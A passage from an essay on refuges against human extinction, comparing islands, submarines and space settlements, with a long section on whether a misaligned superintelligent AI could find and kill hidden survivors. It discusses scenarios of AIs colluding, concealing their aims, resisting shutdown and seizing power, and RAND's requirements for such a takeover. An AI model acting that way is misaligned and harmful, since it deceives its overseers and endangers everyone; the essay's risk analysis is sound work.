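They then ranked the eight on 13 factors, including energy, manufacturing, political stability, defence and education, and averaged the ranks. Australia again came first, New Zealand second and Iceland third. But in an average, a strength in one area can offset a weakness that would be fatal. New Zealand's exported milk powder alone could supply about 90 per cent of its people's dietary energy needs in a severe nuclear winter. Producing it, however, requires fuel for milk tankers and spare parts for dairy factories, and the country's only oil refinery stopped refining in 2022. Boyd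 and Wilson warn that if trade ended, broken parts and dwindling fuel could return New Zealand to something like 18th-century farming.

Australia produces more than three times as much energy as it uses, but mainly as coal and gas. It imports most of its petrol and diesel, much of it from the same Asian refineries that supply New Zealand. The two best-placed countries could therefore run short of fuel at the same time.

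Farmers would also have to adapt. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* cites estimates that a nuclear winter would cut New Zealand's crop yields by 8 to 61 per cent. Cooling of 3 degrees would delay the wheat harvest in Canterbury by about 40 days, and in Southland, farther south, grain might not ripen at all.

Jehn and colleagues examined a wider range of dangers, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, cyberattacks, solar storms and pandemics. They reviewed 152 documents and found no place that could withstand every danger. Australia did best, but its alliance with the United States could make it a nuclear target. New Zealand has active volcanoes and lies in a zone exposed to solar storms. Iceland is so far north that it would cool sharply. Jehn and colleagues based their comparison partly on how often the literature named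 each country, and they say the result is not a definitive ranking. Boyd also co-wrote the review, which relies heavily on his earlier work, so it is only weak confirmation of the rankings.

Some of the qualities they recommend also conflict. A country with modern industry can make its own medicines, but one with simple farms and few machines is disrupted less when the power grid fails. Even Australia can't fully have both, which is one reason to want survivors in several kinds of places.

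### What happened when islands closed their borders

During the 1918–19 influenza pandemic, some islands in the South Pacific quarantined arriving ships. McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008) compared the results in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*. Strict quarantine required everyone on board to wait before landing, while partial quarantine let passengers without symptoms go ashore at once.

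| Place | Quarantine | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American Samoa | strict, 5 days | 0 |
| Tasmania | strict, 7 days | 0.8 |
| Mainland Australia | strict, 7 days | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | strict, 7 days, imposed by Australia | under 10 |
| New Zealand | none | 7.4 |
| Fiji | partial | 52 |
| Tahiti | partial | 190 |
| Western Samoa | none | 190 to 220 |

The two Samoas are the most convincing comparison because they are neighbours with closely related populations. American Samoa had no recorded influenza deaths, even when the disease arrived in 1920, while Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. Quarantine wasn't the only thing that mattered, though. New Zealand had no systematic border control but lost a much smaller share of its people than Fiji, perhaps because of better living conditions or some earlier immunity.

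Strict quarantine mostly delayed influenza. The disease eventually reached all four places that used it, and New Caledonia had its outbreak in July 1921. Turchin and Green write in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that New Caledonia had no deaths from the pandemic, but that is true only if the 1921 outbreak is excluded. The delay still seems to have saved lives. Tasmania's chief health officer noted that the disease was milder when it reached the island, although McLeod and colleagues could not establish why.

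Choosing the four successes also makes quarantine look easier than it was. *Back to the Future* reports that ship quarantines failed to keep the second wave out of most countries that tried them, either because the virus had already arrived or because infected people without symptoms got through. Slow travel helped the countries that succeeded. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* explains that ships had often been at sea so long that any outbreak on board was over before they reached port. By 2009, according to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*, airlines flew to every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and Pitcairn, so a passenger could arrive before falling ill.

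COVID-19 showed that governments can still close borders in the age of air travel. Jehn and colleagues cite a comparison of excess deaths (those above the number expected in normal years) in which islands had 65 per 100,000 people and other places had 194. Islands did better even though their health systems generally scored worse on preparedness. In 2020 and 2021, places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths than in normal years, while the others had about 167 excess deaths per 100,000. Some of the places that succeeded were not islands, so a well-guarded land border can work too.

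Even well-organised quarantines leaked. In mid-2020 the virus escaped from quarantine hotels in Melbourne and caused an outbreak that killed nearly 800 people. Most of Australia stayed free of it because the other states closed their borders. People would probably take quarantine more seriously in a more lethal pandemic, but one leak would do far more damage. Supplies might also stop if too few sailors were willing to work. McLeod and colleagues suggest that islands could keep trading if the crews of ships and aircraft stayed on board.

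### The case for very remote islands

The countries at the top of these rankings have millions of inhabitants and busy airports. Turchin and Green also consider places with very few people. Their ideal island is several thousand kilometres from any large settlement and has between 100 and 1,000 inhabitants, fertile land, a harbour, hills to protect people from tsunamis, and no airport.

Their favourite is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean about 3,000 kilometres from Réunion. The return trip by ship takes 28 days. The main island has fresh water, edible plants, mountains over 1,000 metres high and a research station with about 45 people.

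Turchin and Green also count 3,000 sheep on Kerguelen. If one sheep provides about 40,000 kilocalories of meat, 45 people living on mutton alone would eat about 900 a year, close to the most the flock could replace. A refuge of 500 people would need 10,000 a year, so they would have to live mostly on fish, seabirds and whatever they could grow in the cold, windy climate. The island also has no large trees, and without timber for ships, survivors might never leave. Turchin and Green propose storing seeds, books and tools on suitable islands in advance, which would cost much less than building a refuge.

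Small islands have a mixed record as refuges. Polynesians once lived on Pitcairn but had disappeared by the time the *Bounty* mutineers arrived in 1790. Archaeologists think the end of trade with larger islands may have been one reason. Turchin and Green call Chatham Island, east of New Zealand, a "proven refuge" because people have lived there for centuries. But isolation protected the island's Moriori people only until 1835, when about 900 armed Māori arrived by ship. Killings, enslavement and disease reduced the Moriori from about 1,700 to 101 within 30 years.

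Remoteness doesn't guarantee that an island will stay out of a war, either. During the Second World War, Germany used remote islands as secret bases, and the Allies sent cruisers to Kerguelen to check whether Germans were hiding there.

### Isolated peoples

Some people already live much as a refuge's inhabitants would have to. The Sentinelese of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, find all their own food and attack almost everyone who lands. They apparently survived the 2004 tsunami unharmed. Turchin and Green suggest they might go on living as before if the rest of humanity disappeared.

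Distance and self-sufficiency protect isolated peoples from dangers that spread through trade, power grids or crowds, but isolation also leaves them with little immunity to common diseases. After loggers first made contact with the Nahua of Peru in 1984, infections killed about half of them within a few years. Miners, ranchers, missionaries and people seeking attention online bring the same danger. In March 2025 an American landed illegally on North Sentinel and left a can of cola on the beach.

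Isolated peoples would also be vulnerable in several global catastrophes. Most uncontacted groups live in the Amazon basin, so a drought that dried out the forest or a government that stopped protecting their land could affect many of them at once. The groups are also small. Turchin and Green estimate that there are probably fewer than 100 Sentinelese, which is low for a population that would have to last for many generations without outsiders.

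There is a strong ethical objection to counting these peoples as humanity's insurance. They never agreed to the role, and asking them would require the contact that endangers them. They also did nothing to create nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. Outsiders who valued a people mainly as a reserve would have a reason to keep them isolated even if those people wanted medicine or trade. Turchin and Green come close to this problem when they discuss peoples of the far north. They worry that hunters who rely on rifles and motor boats will lose older survival skills. They suggest that preserving those skills may help defend humanity against extreme cooling, though the hunters might reasonably prefer modern equipment.

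Predicting that an isolated people would survive a catastrophe does not give them a duty to do so. Their own interests are reason enough to protect their land and their choice to avoid contact, regardless of any estimate of extinction risk. They would also be a small part of the survivors if trade and electricity failed. Jehn and colleagues expect harvests to hold up where farmers use little fertiliser or pesticide, and hundreds of millions of smallholders already farm this way.

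### Submarines

A nuclear submarine can move away from danger, make fresh water and oxygen from seawater, and operate for years without refuelling. In earlier work on refuges at sea, Turchin and Green therefore propose preparing submarines to help restart civilisation. The cheapest step, supplying existing military submarines with seeds, books and tools and adding more women to their crews, would cost up to 100 million dollars. Converting one retired submarine would cost up to about a billion dollars, and a fleet of ten purpose-built refuges about 100 billion.

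Their main example is the American Ohio class, which carries 155 people and 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each. Taking out the missiles would free 1,416 tonnes for supplies. At 5 kilograms per person per day,

1,416,000 / (155 × 5) = 1,827 days,

or five years. This allows for clothing, medicine and spare parts as well as food. On 0.6 kilograms of dry food a day and nothing else, the same weight would last about 40 years.

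The hull would fail long before that. Corrosion and marine growth damage it, and Turchin and Green think a submarine can last at most about five years without an overhaul in port. They also call carbon dioxide build-up a constant problem, but nuclear submarines already remove the gas with reusable absorbents. The longest known stays under water have lasted only about three months, but a crew could surface once the air was safe, which would make five years at sea more plausible.

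Retired submarines may also be worse value than they appear. The US Navy plans to keep its Ohio-class submarines in service for about 42 years, so a converted one would have an old hull and a reactor nearly out of fuel.

Turchin and Green reported that the US Navy had selected 50 women for the Ohio submarines in 2016. Each submarine has two crews that take turns, so only a few women would be on any boat at sea. With 150 men and 5 women, the effective breeding population would be about 19. More balanced crews would fix this at little cost. Several submarines could also meet afterwards, though they would risk passing on infections.

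A fleet of submarines would be safer than one large ark, because a single accident would be less likely to destroy everything. But ten identical submarines would share the same design faults and would all need a dock after about five years, so having ten would not help if the danger lasted seven. Turchin and Green suggest designing the submarines for different disasters and giving each one its own island with docks and stores. Navies hunt submarines, so a refuge might also need to show that it was harmless. Turchin and Green suggest painting it yellow and having it broadcast a sound signal that the crew could switch off.

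Turchin and Green estimate that submarines would have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of saving humanity, depending on the event. They use asteroids to answer Beckstead's objection that most catastrophes are too small or too large for refuges to matter. Asteroids about 10 kilometres across are 30 times rarer than those of 1 kilometre, and those of 100 kilometres are another 30 times rarer. If submarines could save humanity only from the middle size, they would matter in about 3 per cent of impacts, while only 0.1 per cent would be too large. This suggests that refuges would usually work against disasters too large to survive without them. The argument applies only to dangers that become rarer in the same way as they grow. Turchin and Green say that no refuge would protect against a malicious superintelligent AI.

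### Why a supplied space settlement is not a refuge

Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, but they depend on deliveries from Earth. If a catastrophe ended the launches, they would have to come home or die. Turyshev argues that a settlement on the Moon or Mars can do useful science or business while importing its medicines and electronics, but it can't preserve humanity unless it can survive without those imports.

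Its endurance depends on whichever essential item runs out first. For each item,

endurance = (stock − minimum needed) / net loss per year.

A settlement with ten years of food but one year of spare air valves can last only one year without resupply. Ships can reach Mars about every 26 months, so if one delivery fails, residents go about 52 months between arrivals. Their food, fuel, medicines and spare parts all have to last that long.

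Making things locally reduces imports but requires more machines, which also wear out. Turyshev calculates that a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1 per cent a year would need about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per resident each year. Making all of it locally would raise the settlement's average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. In another example, a local production line cuts deliveries over ten years from 1,000 tonnes to 419. That is a large saving if supply ships come regularly, but the remaining imports could still include something the settlement can't live without.

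People would also have to raise healthy children on Mars. In the experiments Turyshev cites, the lowest gravity that preserved certain muscle functions in mice was 0.67 times Earth's, whereas Martian gravity is 0.38 times. The mouse result doesn't set a limit for humans, and nobody knows whether people could go through pregnancy and childhood normally in Martian gravity. Turyshev thinks habitats supplied from Earth are credible goals for the next 10 to 20 years, but gives no date for an independent population.

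A late refuge also protects less. Suppose humanity on Earth has a 1 per cent chance of dying out over the next century, spread evenly, and an independent colony would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving. If the colony were ready today, it would lower the risk of total extinction by 0.9 percentage points. If it takes 30 years to become independent, it covers only the last 70, and the reduction is

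1% × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 percentage points.

Turyshev chose these numbers to illustrate the effect of delay, not as forecasts. He also compares space with protection on Earth. If money spent on prevention and shelters here would avert half of the possible extinctions, a more expensive colony would have to avert more than half to be worth building for safety alone. A shelter on Earth already has breathable pressure, normal gravity and accessible water, which a colony would have to provide or do without.

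Turchin and Green suggest a cheaper test on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic, where researchers already run a small seasonal station that simulates life on Mars. If people can't build a self-sustaining base there, they argue, they certainly can't build one on Mars.

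## When the threat is an agent that looks for survivors

A hostile agent can keep looking for anyone who escaped, whereas fallout decays and an epidemic can run out of people to infect. Beckstead expected such an agent to destroy any survivors but did not explain how. Other writers have since tried to explain how an AI might do it, and why it might fail.

### How the last survivors might die

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which humans go extinct in 2030. An American company and its Chinese rival both build superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Both systems are misaligned, so they pursue goals their makers did not intend. By the end of 2028, AI-managed factories are making a million robots a month. The two systems then agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1,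 which people come to trust as diseases and poverty disappear. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

The scenario covers the hunt for survivors in half a sentence and doesn't explain how drones would detect a submarine or a shelter deep in rock. Its robot economy would provide enough drones for a search over land. If output doubled every year, the factories would make about 32 million robots by mid-2030. If a tenth of these were search drones, they could fly the 358 million sensor-hours of a random search over land in about five days, but they wouldn't see people in caves. The scenario describes itself as one of many possible futures and compares predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

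AISafety.info, a project of specialists and volunteers, argues in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* that an AI in full control of the world could kill everyone without hunting for survivors. Its industry could expand until factories and data centres covered the land or their waste heat made the planet uninhabitable. People in remote places would then die even if the AI never considered them a threat.

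How soon this would happen depends on how fast the industry grows. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose machines released a tenth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, or 12,000 terawatts. The planet would warm by about 6 degrees from that alone, and by considerably more once the warmer air held more water vapour. The time needed is

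years = doubling time × log₂(12,000 / 20),

which is about 9.2 doublings. With a doubling time of 20 years, roughly that of today's economy, it takes about 185 years. With a doubling time of one year, it takes nine. The heat would have to come from a source such as nuclear fusion, because solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. Enough panels would, however, cover the land that people need for food.

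An AI that killed people through its industry, without intending harm, would be a hazard rather than a hostile agent. That hazard would grow instead of fading, so a bunker with ten years of food would only postpone its occupants' deaths.

A pseudonymous writer, A. Nobody, makes the strongest claim about tracking in a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the post, an AI bent on extinction would confirm every person's death and would find any hiding place that appeared in even one record. The argument relies mainly on the idea that a superintelligence would foresee whatever people tried. It may be able to foresee their plans, but it still couldn't recover a record that nobody made or use a camera to see through rock. Even with access to every existing record, it wouldn't have a complete list of people, since hundreds of millions have no official identification. The post ends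 with ChatGPT agreeing that nobody could survive, which adds no evidence.

All these accounts assume that the AI controls machines that work without people and has as much time as it needs. The accounts that involve a hunt also assume that the AI has a motive to finish the hunt.

### Machines that work without people

An AI that killed the people who run its power stations would soon stop working, unless machines could do their jobs. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records one speaker who thinks this dependence protects humanity. The speaker expects superintelligence to arrive before AI systems can maintain and reproduce themselves, and thinks that if civilisation collapsed before they could, the AI would die out and some people would survive.

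This argument applies to an AI that attacks too early. In *AI 2027*, people help build the factories and investors pay for them, and Consensus-1 attacks only after the robots can manage without their help or money.

One estimate is that a robot economy could double in about a year, partly on the grounds that a modern car factory makes about its own weight in cars within a year. This comparison makes fast growth look easier than it is, because a car factory buys its steel, chips and machine tools from other companies and could not build a second factory out of cars. An economy without people would have to make all of those inputs itself. If that took decades to set up, the AI would need human workers for that long.

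Michael Vermeer's team at RAND also concluded that an AI would have to be able to carry on without people. He explains in Scientific American that the team asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Nuclear weapons seemed insufficient, even if the AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

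The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but with the "key limitation" that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. The team also studied greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide, which in large enough amounts could leave no habitable place on Earth. An AI that used them would not have to find anyone, though it would have to hide a huge industrial operation from international monitors.

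Vermeer lists four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to conceal what it was doing
- the ability to continue after those people were gone

The team concluded that the AI would fail if it lacked any of these. The four requirements are probably not independent, because an AI clever enough to gain control of factories might well be persuasive and able to run them alone. If each requirement had an independent probability of 10 per cent, the chance of all four would be 0.01 per cent. But suppose the objective and the physical control each have a probability of 10 per cent, and each of the other two has a probability of 90 per cent once those are in place. The chance of all four is then 0.8 per cent, about 80 times higher. These numbers are only an illustration. Vermeer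 gives none, but he thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident.

Critics of the RAND work object that a superintelligence would not have to choose among the three dangers the researchers studied. They also point out that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone to take control. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, or 0.013 per cent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that took power in a similar way could kill everyone else later, by any means and over any length of time.

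The critics are right that taking control is easier than causing extinction, and that RAND concentrated on extinction. But a surrender doesn't reveal where everyone is. Historians estimate that about 28,000 Jews went into hiding in the occupied Netherlands and that more than half of them survived, although the occupiers controlled the country and had unusually good population registers. Those in hiding depended on people who brought them food and ration cards, and on the Allied armies that ended the occupation after five years. If an AI had defeated every army and replaced every official, people in hiding might have no one to help them and no prospect of liberation.

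Today's AI systems don't meet the conditions for such a takeover. They run in data centres that people build, power and repair. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND report found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if people gave it enough access and authority. In October 2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argued that an AI process that devastated institutions worldwide would still need another mechanism to kill all the survivors.

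### When the defenders have AI too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a reply to *AI 2027* in July 2025. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted the essay and answered it in comments.

Buterin's main objection is that the scenario gives one AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

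He gives a rough calculation for airborne disease. Cleaner air might reduce transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and simple ways of strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce it by a factor of

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to one or fewer, and the outbreak would stop growing. Buterin says the measures would stop even measles, but he puts their combined effect at a 10 to 20-fold reduction, and a tenfold reduction would not be enough. He also assumes each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. He leaves out mirror life and tiny armed drones, although he thinks people could defend against those too.

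Buterin expects such a war to harm people, but he argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose. This assumes that the AI could keep its position without attacking. An AI that expected people to switch it off next month would have less reason to hold back.

His defences work only if local authorities run their own security without relying on Consensus-1, and if the AI can neither disable their systems by hacking nor persuade people that defence is unnecessary. He is most optimistic about preventing hacking, because if good bug-finding AI is available to everyone, developers can use it to remove flaws before they release a program. He proposes that people counter persuasion by using their own AI to check what other systems tell them.

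Kokotajlo suspects that a real takeover would be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike, and says that he and his co-authors were under pressure to keep the story simple. He also agrees that a friendly superintelligence could prepare for any particular attack in time, but he disagrees about who would own it. He expects the leading companies to absorb or crush their competitors, so that the same misaligned AIs would be designing the filters and sensors. Those AIs could neglect the one defence that mattered without making anyone suspicious enough to shut them down.

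He adds that defenders who survived the first attack would still have to win the war that followed. France might protect its power grid and computers from hackers, for example, but would then face an army of robots built in the United States and China.

Much of the disagreement is about how far the defenders lag behind. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lag would probably be fatal. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson replies that installing equipment across the world takes years, so six months should matter much less. The attacker would be slowed too, because it must build factories and robots before it can do without people. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of one another and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. He thinks this unlikely, because making an AI trustworthy would probably delay a company by more than three months.

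Having several AIs would not help much if they all had harmful goals. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thinks they might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Others reply that one AI might get a better deal by helping people defeat the rest. Thane Ruthenis objects that people could not make a superintelligence keep its side of the deal. Davidson argues that people could at least use courts and contracts to make their own promises believable, whereas an AI plotting to seize power is already breaking its promises to someone.

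An independent defender would help people in hiding even if it could not prevent the first attack. It could force the agent to use its drones elsewhere, tell them where the drones were searching, and eventually defeat the agent. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the survivors in bunkers have no such ally.

### A motive to finish

Many forecasters in the 2022 tournament doubted that an AI would bother to kill everyone. They argued that tracking down the last groups would take enormous resources, and that people in remote places would pose no threat. One team compared villagers in Papua New Guinea to raccoons, which humans have no reason to exterminate. Another pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara. Some forecasters thought that even an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have little reason to search every small island and jungle village.

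The comparison with raccoons holds only if the AI leaves people's habitat intact. People have driven many species to extinction by clearing their habitat, without hunting down every last animal. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* makes this argument in reply to the forecasters, but it assumes an economy that keeps growing across the planet. If the AI stopped growing, or moved its industry into space early on, remote groups could survive without posing a threat to it.

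A. Nobody argues from a different motive. People can plan and rebuild technology, so even one survivor would be a risk to the AI, and a rational AI would eliminate a risk of even 0.000001 per cent. But removing a risk also takes resources. Suppose an AI values its resources in proportion to their amount and faces a 0.000001 per cent chance of losing them all to survivors. It should give up at most a hundred-millionth of them to remove that risk. The world economy produces about 120 trillion dollars a year, so an AI in control of all of it should spend no more than about 1.2 million dollars a year on the search, which wouldn't pay for a million drones.

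If the AI's economy grew a thousandfold, the same reasoning would justify spending $1.2 billion a year. An AI that cared about its own survival above everything else would spend more. But it would also have other risks to reduce, such as a fault in its own software or the rise of a rival AI, many of them probably larger than the risk from a few families in a cave. The argument in the post therefore gives an AI a reason to search, but it doesn't show that the search would go on until nobody was left.

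The last part of an eradication effort can take far longer than the rest. When the campaign to eradicate polio began in 1988, the world had an estimated 350,000 cases a year. By 2000 health workers had reduced this to about 700, but in 2024 they still found 99 cases of wild polio, in places that vaccinators had trouble reaching. The campaign has continued for decades because stopping would let the disease spread again. An AI that expected humans to become a problem again if it stopped might be just as persistent.

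In the discussion of Buterin's essay, a reader called Viliam argues that survivors hidden underground for decades would not matter, because the AI would detect and bomb them as soon as they tried to build anything important. This is a reason for pessimism about humanity's future, as Viliam intends. But it supports the forecasters on the narrower question of extinction, because an AI that can ignore people who stay hidden has no urgent reason to find them.

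An AI that cared about people even slightly might let some of them live. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* includes this among its exceptions and mentions that it might come about through a deal. Only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so an AI that could use the Sun's entire output could leave all of that light to people and lose almost none of its energy supply. Early on, however, nearly all the AI's mines and factories would be on Earth, and people would occupy much of the land and use much of the power it wanted. A slight concern for people might therefore be too weak to protect them in this early period, when they would need it most.

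What exactly the AI cares about also matters. In *AI 2027*, robots scan the brains of the dead so that the AI can study or revive them later. It also creates human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of its work. So an AI could place some value on human minds and still kill every human alive.

### How long the agent can keep looking

Patience favours the searcher because even a small risk of discovery adds up over time, as it did over Tom Phillips's trips for supplies. The outcome changes if the agent gradually loses interest. Let h(t) be the rate of discovery at time t. The chance that a group is still undiscovered at time T is

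exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

The table compares a rate that stays at 1 per cent a year with one that starts at 1 per cent and halves every 20 years.

| Years in hiding | Still undiscovered, constant rate | Still undiscovered, rate halves every 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 92% |
| 50 | 61% | 79% |
| 100 | 37% | 76% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 75% |

The two searches have almost the same results in the first decade. After 500 years, one has found nearly every group, while the other has missed three quarters of them. So even an agent with unlimited time needs a lasting motive to keep searching. Both columns assume that a group can feed itself. People who live on stored food have to come out within a few years, even if no one is still searching.

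The agent may not last forever either. It could suffer a fault that it can't repair, lose a war with a rival, or change its goals. Suppose this happens at a constant rate g, and the agent discovers a particular group at a constant rate h. The chance that the agent stops before it finds the group is

g / (g + h).

If a group's rate of discovery and the agent's rate of ending, g, are both 1 per cent a year, the group has a 50 per cent chance of outlasting the agent. With ten self-sufficient groups that each face the same independent rate of discovery, the agent finds them all only if its own end comes after all ten discoveries. Each of these eleven events is equally likely to come last, so the chance that at least one group outlasts the agent is 10 in 11, or 91 per cent. If the agent is ten times more durable, with g at 0.1 per cent, that chance falls to about 25 per cent.

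These examples assume that finding one group doesn't help the agent find another. But captured radios, maps or people could lead it from one group to the next, so a single discovery could doom all the groups that stayed in touch. Groups that never made contact would be safer but would have more trouble building a lasting population.

Some forecasts also compare the risk over different periods. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated how likely extinction from AI would be if artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labour) had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters gave a median of 1 per cent for extinction by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200. AI specialists gave medians of 6 and 7 per cent. The superforecasters thus placed much of the risk after 2100, while the specialists placed most of it before then. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, avoiding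 extinction for a fixed period is different from avoiding it in the long run.

### Which premise each side rejects

| View | Machines that work without people | Motive to finish | Enough time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027* | yes, after people help build them | yes, people are in the way | yes, no rival is left |
| *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* | yes | not needed | yes |
| A. Nobody | yes | yes, any survivor is a risk | yes |
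| Speaker in *Why They Disagree* | no | not discussed | no, the AI dies out |
| Vermeer in Scientific American | possible, but very hard | possible | possible, if it can act after a collapse |
| Sceptical tournament forecasters | doubtful | no, for remote groups | only considered up to 2100 |
| Buterin in Kokotajlo | yes, but defenders have them too | yes | no, if independent defenders remain |

The optimists reject different premises, so the same evidence would not change all their minds. A fully automatic chip factory would weaken the case of the speaker who expects an AI to die out with civilisation. Such a factory would matter less to Buterin if many independent groups had one. It would not affect the forecasters' point about motive. Evidence that AI systems reliably cared about people would do more to reassure A. Nobody than any improvement in bunkers.

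If an AI's growth makes the Earth uninhabitable, it could kill everyone without having a motive to hunt survivors. If it never expands that far, the pessimists' case depends on a search for hidden people, which is the part that *AI 2027* and A. Nobody explain least.

### What advocates of refuges claim

Most of the strongest advocates of refuges have not claimed that refuges would stop an AI. A small working group that planned a new refuge project said it would protect against many kinds of danger, but only those that are not agents. Turchin and Green, who favour islands and submarines, likewise exclude a malicious superintelligence. Baum and colleagues want refuges that can resist hostile outsiders after a catastrophe, but a refuge that could keep out a gang of armed survivors might fall to an army of robots within a day.

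Refuges have a better chance against hostile human groups. A government or armed group needs food and recruits, its members can refuse orders, and it can lose a war or an election. A hidden community that can feed itself for ten years might well outlast such a group.

Refuges could also matter if an AI started killing people and others stopped it partway, which is another of the exceptions in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* The occupants would only need to stay hidden and supplied until somebody else defeated the AI, so the refuge would have to be secret as well as strong. This makes it hard to design one refuge for every danger, because a fallout shelter should be easy to find.

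## What this means for resilience planning

A shelter matters only after every earlier defence against a disaster has failed. A government or charity with limited money therefore has to compare shelters with measures that act sooner, such as arms control or a quick response to an outbreak. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a simple model for this comparison.

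### Three layers of defence

Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps enough people alive to recover. A danger causes extinction only if it gets past all three, so its probability of doing so is

p = c × g × e.

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

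Suppose c is 10 per cent, g is 20 per cent and e is 5 per cent. Then p is 0.1 per cent, and halving any of the three lowers it to 0.05 per cent. Comparing changes in percentage points would be misleading, because lowering g by 5 points reduces p by a quarter, while lowering e by 2.5 points halves it.

The planner should therefore ask what each halving costs. If the first halving costs 1 billion dollars for e, 3 billion for g and 10 billion for c, the money should go to e first. That uses up the cheapest improvements to e, so halving it again might cost 4 billion, in which case the next 3 billion should go to g. A large enough budget will cover all three layers, which is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend defence in depth. A small budget may be best spent entirely on one layer.

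Sometimes spending on one layer would achieve little. A large asteroid impact would cause global damage almost at once, so g is close to 100 per cent and hard to change. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food.

The three halvings reduce the risk of extinction equally, but they don't prevent the same number of expected deaths. Suppose a global catastrophe kills half of the world's 8.2 billion people even when humanity survives. Halving c then prevents about 43 million expected deaths, while halving e prevents about 2 million. A planner who cares mainly about people alive today should pay far more for prevention than for refuges, but one who gives great weight to future generations may value the two almost equally.

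A hostile agent makes e harder to estimate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the danger from such an agent "agency risk", and think that isolated, self-sufficient refuges like Jebari's might help even against it. But a refuge that lowers e while the agent doesn't know about it may no longer do so once the agent has read the plans.

### What a shelter is worth

Adding up a shelter's benefit over all the threats it might face gives

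value = Σ (probability of the threat × gain in humanity's chance of survival).

In the layered model, the probability that one threat causes a global catastrophe is c × g, and e is the probability that such a catastrophe leads to extinction. The gain from a shelter is the amount by which it lowers e, so it can't be larger than e. If humanity would survive 98 per cent of nuclear wars without a refuge, even a perfect one would add only 2 percentage points to the chance of survival.

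The simplest illustration counts only disasters that would kill everyone if nobody built the shelter. Suppose 80 per cent of this risk comes from a hostile agent against which the shelter adds nothing, and 20 per cent from hazards where it raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The average gain is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points.

The table varies the split for a shelter programme that costs 1 billion dollars, with a total risk of 1 per cent.

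| Share of risk from hostile agents | Average gain in survival chance | Fall in extinction risk | Cost of lowering the risk by 0.01 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 points | 0.1 points | $100 million |
| 50% | 5 points | 0.05 points | $200 million |
| 80% | 2 points | 0.02 points | $500 million |
| 95% | 0.5 points | 0.005 points | $2 billion |
| 99% | 0.1 points | 0.001 points | $10 billion |

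Two planners who agree about everything a shelter can do may therefore differ a hundredfold in their estimates of its value for money. This is because the total risk is the same in every row, so more risk from hostile agents means less from everything else. But a planner who becomes more worried about AI, and no less worried about pandemics, has no reason to value a pandemic refuge less. She may still spend the money on AI safety instead, since that is now the larger problem.

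The 80 per cent is close to what the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament believed. Their median extinction risks by 2100 add up to about 0.47 per cent, with 0.38 from AI and 0.09 from other dangers, although medians from separate questions don't strictly add up. A refuge programme that prevented one in ten of the extinctions from other dangers would lower the total risk by 0.009 percentage points, or about one chance in 11,000.

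A refuge that prevented 2.4 per cent of the AI extinctions would do as much good. The assumption that shelter gives no protection against a hostile agent therefore matters a great deal, and it is too pessimistic if someone else has a fair chance of defeating the agent.

### Costs of the alternatives

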